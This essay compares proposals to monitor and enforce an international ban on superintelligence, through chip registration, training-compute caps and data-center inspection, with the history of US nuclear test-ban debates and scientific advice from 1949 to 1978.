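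*The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) predicts that military AI running in massive data centers will control enormous drone forces, and that AI will therefore strongly favor major powers over smaller rivals. If this is right, a country has more to lose by falling behind, and so more reason to cheat on a limit. But monitors would also have fewer countries to watch, and they would be looking for very large buildings.

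Sebastian Mallaby is less sure that the most advanced model decides the race. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* (2026), he suggested that the country that puts AI to work across its economy may win. If so, a limit on the most powerful models would set each country back less than the race argument assumes, because both could still expand their use of the models they have.

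Supporters of a ban have a different answer. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that no country would want to rush ahead if it understood the danger, because superintelligence would kill its own people too. Nuclear testing was different, because a successful secret test helped the country that carried it out. The page's example of North Korea, which has never used its nuclear weapons, is less convincing, because North Korea built them in defiance of international law, and an AI treaty would have to prevent countries from building the technology.

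The answer also works only for governments that accept the warning. Suppose a government thinks extinction would be a hundred times as bad as winning the race would be good. It should race if it puts the chance of extinction below about 1 percent. LeCun's estimate is below that, while the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5 percent. A country whose leaders trust LeCun therefore has much more reason to cheat than one whose leaders trust Hinton, and neither country can be sure whom the other's leaders believe.

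### Banning jet engines in 1920

In June 2026 Francis Fukuyama, the political scientist who wrote *The End of History and the Last Man*, shared Andrea Miotti's article *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). Miotti runs the campaign group ControlAI. LeCun answered Fukuyama by comparing such a treaty to a ban on jet engines in 1920.

The first jet aircraft flew in 1939. In 1920 nobody could have written a sensible rule about which parts or experiments to forbid to prevent jets, and a successful ban would have deprived the world of cheap long-distance travel. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, made a similar objection in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. He argued that no test distinguishes superintelligence from existing AI, or research that leads to it from research that does not, so an effective ban on superintelligence would have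 to stop nearly all advanced AI work.

Germany's breach of an earlier arms limit also gives LeCun's position some support. The Treaty of Versailles, which took effect in 1920, forbade Germany to have an air force. Germany secretly trained military pilots in the Soviet Union from the mid-1920s and openly announced its new air force in 1935.

Governments have banned weapons before anyone used them, including nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967 and lasers designed to blind soldiers in 1995. A treaty also doesn't have to define superintelligence if it limits something that developers already do, such as training very large models. Superintelligence today differs from the jet engine in 1920, when no company was building larger machines every year in the declared hope of inventing one and no leading engineers were warning that it might kill everybody.

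LeCun's comparison is therefore more convincing about the drawbacks of a limit than about its feasibility. The bans of 1967 and 1995 did not restrict civilian rockets or lasers, while a limit on training would also delay useful AI. Whether the delay is worth it depends on the size of the danger, which LeCun and Hinton disagree about.

### Counting chips and watching data centers

Miotti argues that governments could enforce a ban because advanced AI needs a large industry that is hard to hide. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia designs most of the leading chips. The largest data centers use as much electricity as a small city. The Federation of American Scientists recently used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

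*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China track AI chips and check how their owners use them. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4.

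An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and training typically uses perhaps 40 percent of that. At that rate, a cheat with one unregistered cluster of sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the cap. A hundred such clusters, linked over the internet, could in principle reach it in a few weeks. Linking distant machines slows training, but in 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model of 10 billion parameters on computers spread over three continents.

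Kaplan's main objection to monitoring is that data centers have many uses. A satellite image cannot show whether a building trains AI, processes shopping orders or streams films. He compares treating every large data center as an attempt at superintelligence to assuming that every speedboat off South America carries drugs. This is a good objection to relying on satellites alone, but inspectors inside the building would recognize AI chips, which differ from the processors in most ordinary data centers. They would find it harder to tell whether the chips were training a new model or answering users' questions, since the same chips can do both.

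The most serious gap, which Miotti admits, is that chips and algorithms keep improving, so within a few years the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor. If better methods halved the necessary computing every year, in five years a model at the 10²⁴ limit would be as capable as one that needs 32 times as much computing today. The institute's researchers would therefore also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. But a few people can do such research on a whiteboard, and a government could easily hide it.

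Supporters of a treaty acknowledge that they are far from a finished design. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* states that its authors are not policymakers or well versed in international law. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a speaker presenting a treaty proposal points to agreements on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and on gases that damage the ozone layer, but warns listeners not to think of the proposal as routine. The biological precedent is worrying because the Soviet Union signed that convention in 1972, when it had no inspection system, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history.

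### What carries over from seismology

Like seismologists, monitors of AI would have to find something and then identify it, and finding a data center is much easier than knowing what it does. They would estimate a model's abilities from the computing used to train it, as seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from its magnitude. Splitting a training run among many small clusters would resemble decoupling an explosion in a cavity, because each cluster would look harmless. The Cowboy and Sterling teams studied cavities by experiment, and governments could study split training runs the same way, by having one group try to hide a run while another tries to find it.

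An explosion in Kazakhstan shakes the ground in Norway whether or not the Soviet Union cooperates, so outsiders could monitor tests for decades without entering the country. With an AI training run, outsiders can detect at most some heat and a large demand for electricity. Anything more requires inspectors, devices on the chips or reports from people inside, and a government can refuse all of these. Khrushchev would accept only two or three inspections a year when Kennedy wanted eight to ten, whereas an AI agreement would probably need continuous access to commercially valuable sites.

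Cheating on a nuclear test ban became harder with every new seismometer and recorded explosion, because the rock under Nevada does not change. In AI, the progress that an agreement is meant to control makes cheating easier, because it reduces the number of chips needed. Governments could delay this by counting chips, but they would have to start before that number became small, and chips already sold are harder to trace than those still in the factory.

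Missing one violation could also do far more harm. A country that hid one nuclear test learned something about one weapon and usually needed more tests. A single hidden training run might produce the system that the agreement was supposed to prevent, and its makers could copy it onto other machines before inspectors arrived. Defenders of a test ban could reasonably say that a few small secret explosions would not matter much. People who think superintelligence could kill everyone cannot use that defense, so they need better monitoring than the test ban did, and they have fewer ways to get it.

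## How presidents and senators chose between nuclear scientists, 1949 to 1963

The officials who decided nuclear weapons policy could not check a seismologist's formula or a bomb designer's calculations, so they had to decide which scientists to believe. Much depended on which scientists reached them. Between 1949 and 1963, much the same group of physicists argued before three presidents and the Senate. The advocates of more weapons work won in 1950 and lost in 1958 and 1963, but by the time of the 1963 loss they had obtained promises that protected most of what they cared about.

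In his 1962 book *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, the political scientist Robert Gilpin argued that these quarrels were largely political. Scientists who agreed about the physics disagreed about what the Soviet Union wanted and whether an arms race could keep anyone safe. If Gilpin was right, an official could not settle these quarrels by identifying the better physicist.

### Truman and the hydrogen bomb

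The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years before most American officials expected it. In early October Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez visited Teller at Los Alamos to ask about the hydrogen bomb, then flew to Washington to promote it. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission, supported them. They failed to persuade David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman. Alvarez later recalled that Lilienthal turned his chair around and looked out of the window.

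The commission already got official scientific advice from its General Advisory Committee. The committee's chairman, Robert Oppenheimer, had directed Los Alamos during the war. Eight of its nine members met on October 29 and 30. General Omar Bradley, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke to them, as did the diplomat George Kennan, Hans Bethe and others.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) agreed on a technical account of the hydrogen bomb and attached its members' recommendations as separate annexes. The members gave the bomb a better than even chance of working within five years, but all eight opposed an all-out effort to build it. Six of them signed an annex arguing that the "extreme dangers to mankind" wholly outweighed any military advantage, and Oppenheimer (1949) sent it to the commission in *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. Rabi and Enrico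 Fermi wrote a separate annex that called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They proposed that the United States invite other countries to promise not to build the bomb, and argued that it would probably notice if one of them broke the promise, because nobody could develop such a weapon without testing it.

Truman spoke to none of these scientists. When he had met Oppenheimer in October 1945, Oppenheimer talked about his guilt over the atomic bomb, and according to Rigden, Truman said afterwards that he never wanted to see Oppenheimer in his office again. Lilienthal gave Truman the committee's views, and three of the five commissioners opposed a crash program, so Rigden overstates a little when he concludes that in 1949 Truman listened only to people eager to build the hydrogen bomb. But Truman was more impressed by a memorandum from the Joint Chiefs, which he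 said made a lot of sense.

On January 31, 1950, Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson brought Truman a recommendation to go ahead. The meeting lasted about seven minutes. According to an official who was there, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when the others indicated they could, he said the United States had no choice.

Truman could answer his question without choosing between the physicists, because both camps thought the Soviet Union could probably build a hydrogen bomb. They disagreed about whether American restraint might lead to Soviet restraint and whether the United States would be in danger if it didn't, but his question covered neither issue. The Federation of American Scientists' *The H-Bomb Crisis* (1950) reprinted his announcement, which made a large new program sound like an old one by directing the commission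 to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

The design Teller was promoting in 1949 didn't work. He and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better one in early 1951, and the United States exploded a device of about 10 megatons in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later. Herbert York, the first director of Livermore, came to think that Oppenheimer's committee had been basically correct. He argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the United States could have waited for signs of a Soviet hydrogen bomb and still responded in time. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a weakness and gone ahead anyway. That is a good answer to anyone who expected a mutual promise to hold, but York's argument doesn't depend on Soviet restraint.

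### Removing Oppenheimer

Oppenheimer kept advising the government until December 1953, when the commission suspended his security clearance. Strauss had become its chairman that summer. The charges concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives before and during the war, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. Its chairman, Gordon Gray, was a university president who later became Eisenhower's national security adviser.

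The commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, used the 1949 report to make Oppenheimer look evasive. In the exchange in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer said that the committee's opposition had not been unqualified and permanent. Robb then read him the line in his own annex that a super bomb should never be produced. Robb also pressed him on his claim that the committee had been surprisingly unanimous. The absent member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, had written to Oppenheimer beforehand that he could not conclude the country should refrain from building the bomb. These were fair questions about Oppenheimer's candor, but they had little to do with whether he would give secrets to the Soviet Union.

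Rabi told the board that the proceeding was unnecessary. Oppenheimer was only a consultant, he testified, and "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him" (transcript in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002). Oppenheimer's contract was due to expire at the end of June, so the government could have let it lapse. But he would still have been the country's most famous physicist, with access to secrets and to other officials who wanted his opinion.

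The board voted two to one against Oppenheimer, and the commission four to one. Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Eighteen* describes how carefully the winning side presented the result. Strauss kept the hydrogen bomb out of the commission's statement to avoid alienating other scientists. Ward Evans, the board's dissenting member, wrote such a weak opinion in favor of clearing Oppenheimer that Gray feared it would discredit the hearing. Gray had Robb, the lawyer who had spent weeks attacking Oppenheimer, rewrite it.

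Teller had testified that he would feel safer if the country's vital interests were in hands other than Oppenheimer's. In July he told Strauss that he had made a "grave mistake" in implying that a man's opinions could make him a security risk. He wanted to explain himself publicly, but Strauss and Robb talked him out of it. The US government vacated the decision against Oppenheimer in 2022, citing an unfair process.

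Removing an opponent's authority has an advantage over answering him, because it also weakens whatever he says next. A visiting physicist claimed to have overheard Oppenheimer say that the worst consequence was that the president would now get the wrong advice on the atom. But many physicists blamed Teller and shunned him. After two weeks at Los Alamos that summer, Teller wrote to a friend that he had felt like Daniel in the lions' den and that Rabi was the worst of the lions.

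### How Teller and Lawrence reached Eisenhower

By 1957 Lawrence had held an official role in arms control for two years. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, had asked him to design a system for inspecting nuclear materials. Nine of the original twelve members of Lawrence's task force came from Livermore. The task force proposed 20,000 to 30,000 inspectors, at a cost of $600 million to $700 million a year. Strauss had endorsed the study because he was confident the Soviet Union would refuse inspection on its soil.

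Teller was open about his opposition to a test ban. At one of the task force's meetings he said he was extremely unhappy about any agreement that began with the word "don't". Louis Ridenour, a former chief scientist of the Air Force, observed that God and Moses had found that wording convenient. York later summed up Teller's position as being that the United States had to test to catch up if it was behind, and to stay ahead if it was ahead. An official could not learn much from such advice about whether the country was ahead or behind, because the advice was the same in both cases. Teller could have replied that in an arms race a country does have to test in both cases.

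Eisenhower's meeting with Lawrence, Teller and Mills on June 24, 1957 came about through Congress. The three had testified about clean weapons to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Senator Henry Jackson had already come back from Livermore impressed by the idea. Representative Sterling Cole, one of the committee's senior Republicans, told Strauss about the planned visit to the White House. Eisenhower later told Rabi that he had seen the three men because the committee asked him to. No scientist who favored a halt to testing was in the room. Rigden quotes Teller as telling the president that a halt would be "a crime against humanity".

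Eisenhower repeated the promise of a clean bomb at his press conference two days later. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, who had also heard the scientists' appeal, was skeptical. According to Brotherhood of the Bomb, he wrote to urge Eisenhower not to reverse his position on a ban.

The June meeting gave Teller and Lawrence a great deal of publicity and changed what Eisenhower said about testing, but he did not reverse his policy. On August 9, 1957, he discussed how long the United States should offer to suspend tests as part of a wider disarmament agreement. Strauss wanted no more than 12 months because he feared for the laboratories, Dulles had recommended 18, and Eisenhower chose 24. Strauss (1957) recorded that day, in *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss*, that Eisenhower had told him he was being unduly pessimistic and that there had been enough "public policy making by scientists".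 Dulles had also reassured Strauss that the Russians would never accept the agreement's other terms.

Rabi also had influence with Eisenhower, who had become his friend while president of Columbia University, where Rabi taught. In August 1956 Eisenhower told Strauss that the United States could accept a ban because Rabi had said American weapons were superior. Eisenhower had also learned enough physics to argue with Strauss, who was defending very large bombs as a way to make up for poor aim. He reminded Strauss that a 40-megaton bomb would do only about 50 percent more damage than a 10-megaton one, because the effects grow with the cube root of the yield. The cube root of four is about 1.6, so the larger bomb's blast would reach about 60 percent further and destroy about two and a half times the area. Eisenhower's figure was therefore too low, but he was right that a bomb four times as powerful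 does much less than four times the damage.

### Eisenhower asks for a common view

Rabi came to see Eisenhower in October 1957 mainly to talk about missiles, though he also told the president that he should not have accepted Teller and Lawrence's views. Rabi's committee believed that the Soviet warhead had a weakness that early American ones had shared. If the United States exploded a 100-kiloton weapon within several miles of it, more than 100,000 feet up, the warhead would go off too soon, with only a small explosion. Soviet designers would probably discover the flaw if they kept testing. A prompt halt to testing might prevent that, and Rabi thought it a tragedy that the United States had not stopped testing before the latest Soviet series.

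The proposal reached Eisenhower partly by luck. It grew out of the work of a panel, led by Bethe, that analyzed Soviet tests for the Air Force. Teller was on the panel until that summer, when he left because of colitis. *Brotherhood of the Bomb* suggests that the proposal would probably not have come up if he had stayed.

Eisenhower found the argument attractive, since he had often said that a country in the lead should agree to stop and freeze its advantage. But he pointed out that agreeing to stop would be a complete and sudden reversal, which he would have to explain to the public and the allies. Strauss questioned the committee's assumptions and said the Soviets could always steal American secrets. Andrew Goodpaster, who was taking notes, raised the danger of hidden tests.

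Eisenhower then asked whether the two groups of scientists respected each other. Considering what had happened since 1954, Rabi answered tactfully that they had known each other for twenty years or more. Goodpaster, whose notes the State Department later published, wrote that Rabi's manner tended to suggest respect, though he had not said so.

The question was sensible for a former general used to reconciling subordinates. If the scientists respected each other, the disagreement was probably honest, and a meeting might resolve it. So Eisenhower told Rabi's group to meet the Atomic Energy Commission's scientists and agree on a common view. Before the meeting with Eisenhower ended, Rabi retreated a little, saying that his group was asking only for a study of a test halt.

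But respect cannot settle a disagreement about whether to trust the Soviet Union. If Gilpin was right, scientists could at best have agreed on how well monitors could detect tests and what each side would lose by stopping. Eisenhower would still have had to weigh those facts himself.

### Killian's committee

Two weeks before that conversation, Rabi had urged Eisenhower to appoint a full-time science adviser. James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, got the job on November 7, 1957, and Rabi's committee soon became the President's Science Advisory Committee, which reported directly to the White House. Until then Eisenhower had got most of his advice on nuclear weapons through Strauss.

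At a National Security Council meeting on January 6, 1958, Stassen proposed a 24-month suspension of tests, monitored by eight to twelve stations in the Soviet Union. Strauss answered that Teller and Lawrence thought several score would be necessary. Eisenhower said he was greatly concerned that the experts differed. Teller had just published an article doubting any inspection system, while Rabi wanted to stop testing if there was adequate inspection. Eisenhower remarked that Stassen apparently believed one group of scientists and Strauss another, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1958).

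Vice President Richard Nixon asked why the Soviet Union wanted a halt so badly if it would freeze an American lead. Dulles supposed that the Soviets had all the weapons they needed for an attack, while the United States did not yet have enough for its defense. Strauss thought they expected to test in secret while the Americans kept their word. Stassen thought they were afraid of other countries getting the bomb. The explanations led to quite different policies, and physicists could not tell Nixon which was right.

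Eisenhower decided against any new proposal for the time being, but at Killian's suggestion he ordered a joint study of what the United States and the Soviet Union would each lose by stopping tests, and whether anyone could monitor a halt. The Atomic Energy Commission discussed the study two days later and noted that conflicting views about detection had made it necessary.

Bethe chaired the working group. *Arms Control and Disarmament*, a volume in the State Department's Foreign Relations of the United States series, lists its ten members, who included Harold Brown of Livermore, two scientists from Los Alamos, and officials from the Air Force, the Defense Department, the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission. The group was far more mixed than Lawrence's task force, and skeptics of a ban had to put their objections to Bethe in person.

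The group delivered its report in late March. The members told the National Security Council that by the end of 1958 the United States should be ahead in nearly every weight class of warhead. Further testing would help both countries, but the Soviet Union would probably improve faster because it was behind. The Soviets would already have warheads for most of their major needs, though, while the United States needed lighter ones. An American submarine missile, for example, had to fly twice as far as a Soviet one to cover comparable targets.

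They also disagreed about how much inspection was enough. Most wanted a system that would catch nearly every test. The CIA's member thought a much smaller one would deter the Soviet Union from any significant secret program. They could not agree on whether a halt would be a net military advantage, which was the question Eisenhower most needed answered.

Bethe (1958) wrote in his covering letter to Killian that all members agreed with the report. But *Brotherhood of the Bomb* reports that General Herbert Loper, the Defense Department's representative, strongly dissented. Loper may have accepted the technical findings but rejected the conclusions others wanted to draw from them. Bethe later recalled that when he presented the report to the National Security Council, only Dulles asked questions, and most of the others listened in "stony silence".

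The science advisory committee then took up the question over three days in April at an Air Force base in Puerto Rico. With one member dissenting, it concluded that a halt after that summer's tests would preserve a lead that the United States would otherwise lose. Officials now had a definite recommendation, but it came from a narrower group than the one that had failed to agree, though Bethe belonged to both. A defender of testing could reasonably complain that Killian had kept the disagreement out of the final advice by changing who gave it.

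### Dulles decides that the difference is small

On April 26 Dulles let both sides make their case to four outside advisers: retired generals Alfred Gruenther and Walter Bedell Smith, and Robert Lovett and John McCloy, who had held senior posts in defense and diplomacy. Dulles enclosed a record of the discussion in *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (1958).

Strauss called testing a false issue because the danger to humanity came from nuclear war. He said a halt would leave the United States without clean warheads for its defensive missiles, which would explode over its own people. Donald Quarles, the deputy defense secretary, added that American needs differed from Soviet ones, so a lead in warhead design did not make a halt fair. Killian replied that his committee had checked the fallout from missile defense and found that the radiation would not reach the danger point even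 if the country fired every warhead it expected to need. He questioned whether marginal improvements justified five more years of tests.

Dulles asked whether further refinements to warheads were worth "the moral isolation of the United States", and did not try to work out which scientists were right about the warheads. He feared losing Japan, Germany and Britain as allies within a few years. Four days later he recommended a conditional suspension to the White House. In that memorandum, published by the State Department (1958), he called Killian's case persuasive but based his own on the slight military gains from testing and the larger political losses.

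This was probably the soundest way for an outsider to use divided experts. Dulles only needed to know that eminent scientists disagreed about whether the military effect was good or bad, which suggested that it was not overwhelming either way. He could then decide on grounds he understood. But if Strauss had been right that a halt would leave the country without a defense against missiles, allied opinion would have been poor compensation, so Dulles had to trust Killian enough to rule that out.

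Diplomatic pressure helped. The Soviet Union had announced a halt to its tests on March 31, just after finishing a large series. The *Editorial Note* on the American response in Foreign Relations of the United States records that Eisenhower liked his press secretary's proposal for a conference on testing and bomb production because it might "make Khrushchev squirm".

Eisenhower also allowed for the laboratories' objections. On July 10 he said a political decision would probably come soon, so the Atomic Energy Commission should add to its current series any tests it really needed. Greene (1958), an assistant to Dulles, recorded this in *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles*. The United States conducted 77 tests in 1958, more than twice as many as the year before. On August 22 Eisenhower announced the suspension, which would begin with the talks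 that autumn.

### Whose advice was normal

After Strauss's term ended in June 1958, Teller needed help to reach Eisenhower. A summary in Foreign Relations of the United States records that Dulles reacted badly that summer to a plan Teller and Libby had sent for limiting fallout while testing continued. In December Teller wanted to warn Eisenhower about the Geneva talks. Strauss suggested a letter, but Teller expected the White House staff to send it to Killian, and the president to see only a "brief and disparaging version" or nothing at all. Strauss thought Teller was probably right and advised him to go through Goodpaster.

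A little over a year earlier, Rabi had tried to undo the effects of a meeting he had not attended. Now Teller was the outsider. His scientific standing was the same, and his knowledge of weapons had, if anything, grown, because he had become Livermore's director that year. He was an outsider because Killian's office had become the usual place to send scientific questions, and people who disagreed with its answers had to explain why the president should hear from them too.

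Teller attacked his opponents' record. In *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss*, Strauss reports him as saying that Rabi, Bethe and Robert Bacher, a Caltech physicist on Killian's committee, had bitterly opposed the hydrogen bomb and that their advice had been "invariably wrong". It is reasonable to ask about an expert's record when nobody can check the expert's current claim. But Teller's example was poor, since people still disagreed about whether building the hydrogen bomb had been wise. He had a better example in the autumn's Nevada tests, which had just shown that the Geneva experts were too optimistic about identifying underground explosions. Eisenhower was also inclined to hold Rabi's 1949 opposition to the hydrogen bomb against him. In their October meeting, Eisenhower said he had always felt that delaying the bomb could have been fatal.

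Lawrence took a different course from Teller. The government sent him to Geneva in July 1958 as one of the American experts, partly to balance the delegation. Bacher, also there, reported that after a week or two they fully agreed on everything essential. Bethe said Lawrence had surprised them. Lawrence fell ill during the conference and died in August, so nobody knows whether he would have broken with Teller in public. His is only one case, but it is the best evidence for Eisenhower's idea that scientists might come to agree if they worked together.

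Eisenhower came to trust Killian's committee partly because its members seemed to want nothing for themselves. Shortly before his death he told Killian that they were among the few people in Washington who seemed to be there "to help the country". George Kistiakowsky, who succeeded Killian, also thought scientists appeared less tainted by particular interests than other advisers. But the committee's members had convictions of their own, and Killian chose them much as Strauss had chosen his scientists. The important improvement was the committee's permanence, which allowed it to order a study, bring in the weapons laboratories and follow the matter for years, whereas Lawrence, Teller and Mills had 40 minutes with Eisenhower.

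In his January 1961 farewell address, Eisenhower warned that public policy could become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite". York later wrote that when he asked Eisenhower whom he had meant, Eisenhower named Teller and the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun.

### The Senate hears both sides

President Kennedy sent the Partial Test Ban Treaty to the Senate on August 8, 1963. This time the two groups of scientists testified to the same committee within days of each other, and legislators could question both. The Foreign Relations Committee, chaired by J. William Fulbright, held most of the public hearings.

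| Witness | Position in 1963 | View of the treaty | Main argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teller | Livermore physicist, former director | Against | Missile defense needs tests in the atmosphere |
| John Foster | Livermore director | Against | Designers would learn too little about weapons' effects |
| Norris Bradbury | Los Alamos director | In favor | The laboratory could keep working with underground tests |
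| Brown | Pentagon research director, former Livermore director | In favor | Missile defense depends more on radar and interceptors |
| York | University chancellor, former Livermore director | In favor | More weapons had not made the country safer |
| Seaborg | Atomic Energy Commission chairman | In favor | Underground tests would keep the laboratories strong |
| General Maxwell Taylor | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | In favor, with safeguards | The military risks were acceptable if the country stayed prepared |

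York, Teller, Brown and Foster were the only people who had ever directed Livermore, and they split two against two. A senator could not have decided by deferring to those with the most experience of designing bombs.

Teller was the most effective opponent. He told the senators that signing the treaty had been a mistake and that ratifying it would be a much greater one. He argued mainly that the Soviet Union had learned from its large tests of 1961 and 1962 how nuclear explosions affect radar and incoming warheads. He said the United States would need similar experiments to build a missile defense and could not do them underground.

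Brown and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara answered that the hard part of missile defense was to find the real warheads among decoys and reach them in time. The Bethe group, which included Brown, had written much the same in 1958. Later events mostly supported them. In 1971 the United States tested the nearly 5-megaton warhead for its Spartan interceptor underground in Alaska, and the system that used it went into service in 1975. Congress shut the system down within months because it cost too much and protected too little. But Teller was right that designers never got to test such a defense against real explosions in the air.

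Fulbright told Kennedy by telephone that Teller had been persuasive. Kennedy replied that an expert with complete conviction was bound to shake anyone with an open mind, and added, "That's the advantage of having a closed mind." He was joking, but the difficulty was real. Teller's conviction showed only how sure he was, and he had been equally sure about the completely clean bomb.

The historian Paul Rubinson argues in *Redefining Science* (2016) that scientists who wanted influence in Washington had to make their case in terms of national security. The hearings support his argument, since the treaty's scientific supporters talked mainly about preserving America's lead and less about the fallout in children's bones that had worried Pauling. Their case suited the senators they had to persuade, but it also implied that anything that threatened the lead, including a ban on underground tests,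 would be a bad idea.

### The price of the treaty

Senators could discount Teller more easily than they could discount the Joint Chiefs. If the chiefs had opposed the treaty, senators who doubted Kennedy would have had a respectable reason to vote no. The chiefs were uneasy. General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force testified that he would probably have opposed the treaty had the government not already signed it. They gave their support in return for four safeguards:

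- An aggressive and continuing program of underground tests.
- Modern weapons laboratories, with enough work to keep their best scientists.
- The ability to resume tests in the atmosphere promptly if the treaty collapsed.
- Better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

The second and third safeguards addressed a complaint dating back to 1957, when Strauss told Eisenhower that a pause in testing would harm the laboratories. The complaint became much more convincing when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. Senator Jackson, who had been impressed by clean bombs at Livermore, pressed for the safeguards and then voted for the treaty.

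A military subcommittee under Senator John Stennis, a Democrat like Kennedy, had questioned many of the same experts, and on September 9 it reported that the treaty would bring serious military disadvantages. Kennedy responded with a letter to the Senate's leaders, promising to carry out the safeguards and pursue underground testing vigorously. Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, read the letter to the Senate and announced his support for the treaty.

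On September 24 the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Kennedy needed 66 of the 99 votes, so the treaty would have failed if fifteen of the senators who voted yes had voted no. Nobody knows how many votes he would have lost without the safeguards, but he clearly thought they were worth promising.

Teller lost the vote but got much of what he had argued for since 1958, when he and Libby proposed a ban on fallout that would still allow underground testing. The United States carried out roughly twice as many nuclear tests after 1963 as before. Livermore and Los Alamos kept their budgets and designers, and the government had promised, as a condition of limiting tests, to keep both laboratories testing.

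## The weapons laboratories and the comprehensive ban, 1977 to today

After 1963 the superpowers tested underground, the public worried less about fallout, and opponents of a complete ban needed a different argument. They found one when President Jimmy Carter, who took office in January 1977, set out to end all nuclear tests. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore told him that without tests they could not keep vouching for the country's existing weapons. *Banning nuclear tests*, Kincade's article on Carter's difficulties, describes a shift of emphasis from whether the United States could catch Soviet cheating to whether its own stockpile was reliable.

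The argument also came from a different kind of expert, the laboratory directors responsible for the weapons. Roger Batzel, who ran Livermore from 1971 to 1988, believed that the credibility of the American deterrent "cannot be assured for long without nuclear testing" (quoted in Physics Today, 1983). Teller had influence because he was famous, and an official could set his opinion against Rabi's or Bethe's. A president could overrule Batzel on foreign policy, but few people outside the laboratories had seen the secret evidence about whether the bombs would work.

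### What could go wrong with a warhead

A thermonuclear warhead begins with a fission bomb called the primary. High explosive crushes a hollow plutonium core, which begins to fission and heats a little hydrogen gas inside it until the gas fuses. The fusion releases neutrons that cause much more fission, a process called boosting. If boosting fails, the primary may be too weak to ignite the rest of the weapon, so a fault in one small part could remove most of the warhead's yield.

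As a weapon ages, its explosives change chemically, its metals corrode, and radiation from its plutonium slowly damages the plutonium itself. Engineers can find many of these faults by taking weapons apart, but someone then has to judge which ones matter. The laboratories said that only people who had designed weapons and watched them explode could do this well. Without tests, those people would retire or move to other work, and their successors would never have seen a test contradict a prediction. In *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability*, Livermore's fullest statement of the case, Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) thought the laboratories might lose this expertise in as little as three to five years.

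Testing never established statistically that the weapons were reliable. In the last decade of American testing, the laboratories fired about one stockpile weapon a year, nearly always a newly made one. A National Academies committee concluded in 2002 that there had been too few tests to provide a statistical basis for confidence. A type of warhead with a 26 percent failure rate would still pass ten tests in a row about one time in twenty, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent would fail, the laboratories would need 299 successes and no failures. So the laboratories' case for testing has to rest on what tests taught designers and on the surprises that tests revealed.

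### Carter's shrinking treaty

Carter at first wanted a permanent ban, and his negotiators persuaded the Soviet Union to accept one. In March 1978 Donald Kerr, the Energy Department official in charge of the weapons program, told a House committee that a permanent ban would undermine confidence in the stockpile. Kerr was testifying against his own president's policy, and Leonard (2017), who traced the dispute through Carter's archives, attributes this to the department's interest in continued testing.

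At a White House meeting on May 2, General David Jones, speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, opposed a ban partly because the laboratory directors said they could not maintain adequate confidence in the weapons without tests. Defense Secretary Harold Brown, the former Livermore director who had testified for the 1963 treaty, favored a treaty of fixed length, with a declared plan to resume testing when it ended. According to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee* meeting, he argued that the plan would shift the burden of proof to those who wanted to extend the treaty.

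On May 20 Carter cut the proposed ban to five years and ruled out even small tests in the kiloton range. According to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*, Energy Secretary James Schlesinger, an ally of the laboratories, argued on June 12 that if Carter would not allow kiloton tests, how well the laboratories kept their skills would depend on whether the ban lasted three years or five. Three days later, Batzel and Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, put their objections to Carter in person at a meeting Schlesinger had arranged.

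Agnew said a few years later, in an interview with Mulkin in *The View from San Diego*, that the meeting had lasted almost two hours and that "there's no question in my mind that Roger and I turned Carter around." He cited as evidence the many enemies they had made on the other side. He also said that people from the national laboratories had credibility because everyone knew they had nothing personal to gain. They did not own shares in the weapons business, but *Physics Today* pointed out that the people who assessed the stockpile also developed new weapons. A ban would have ended much of that work.

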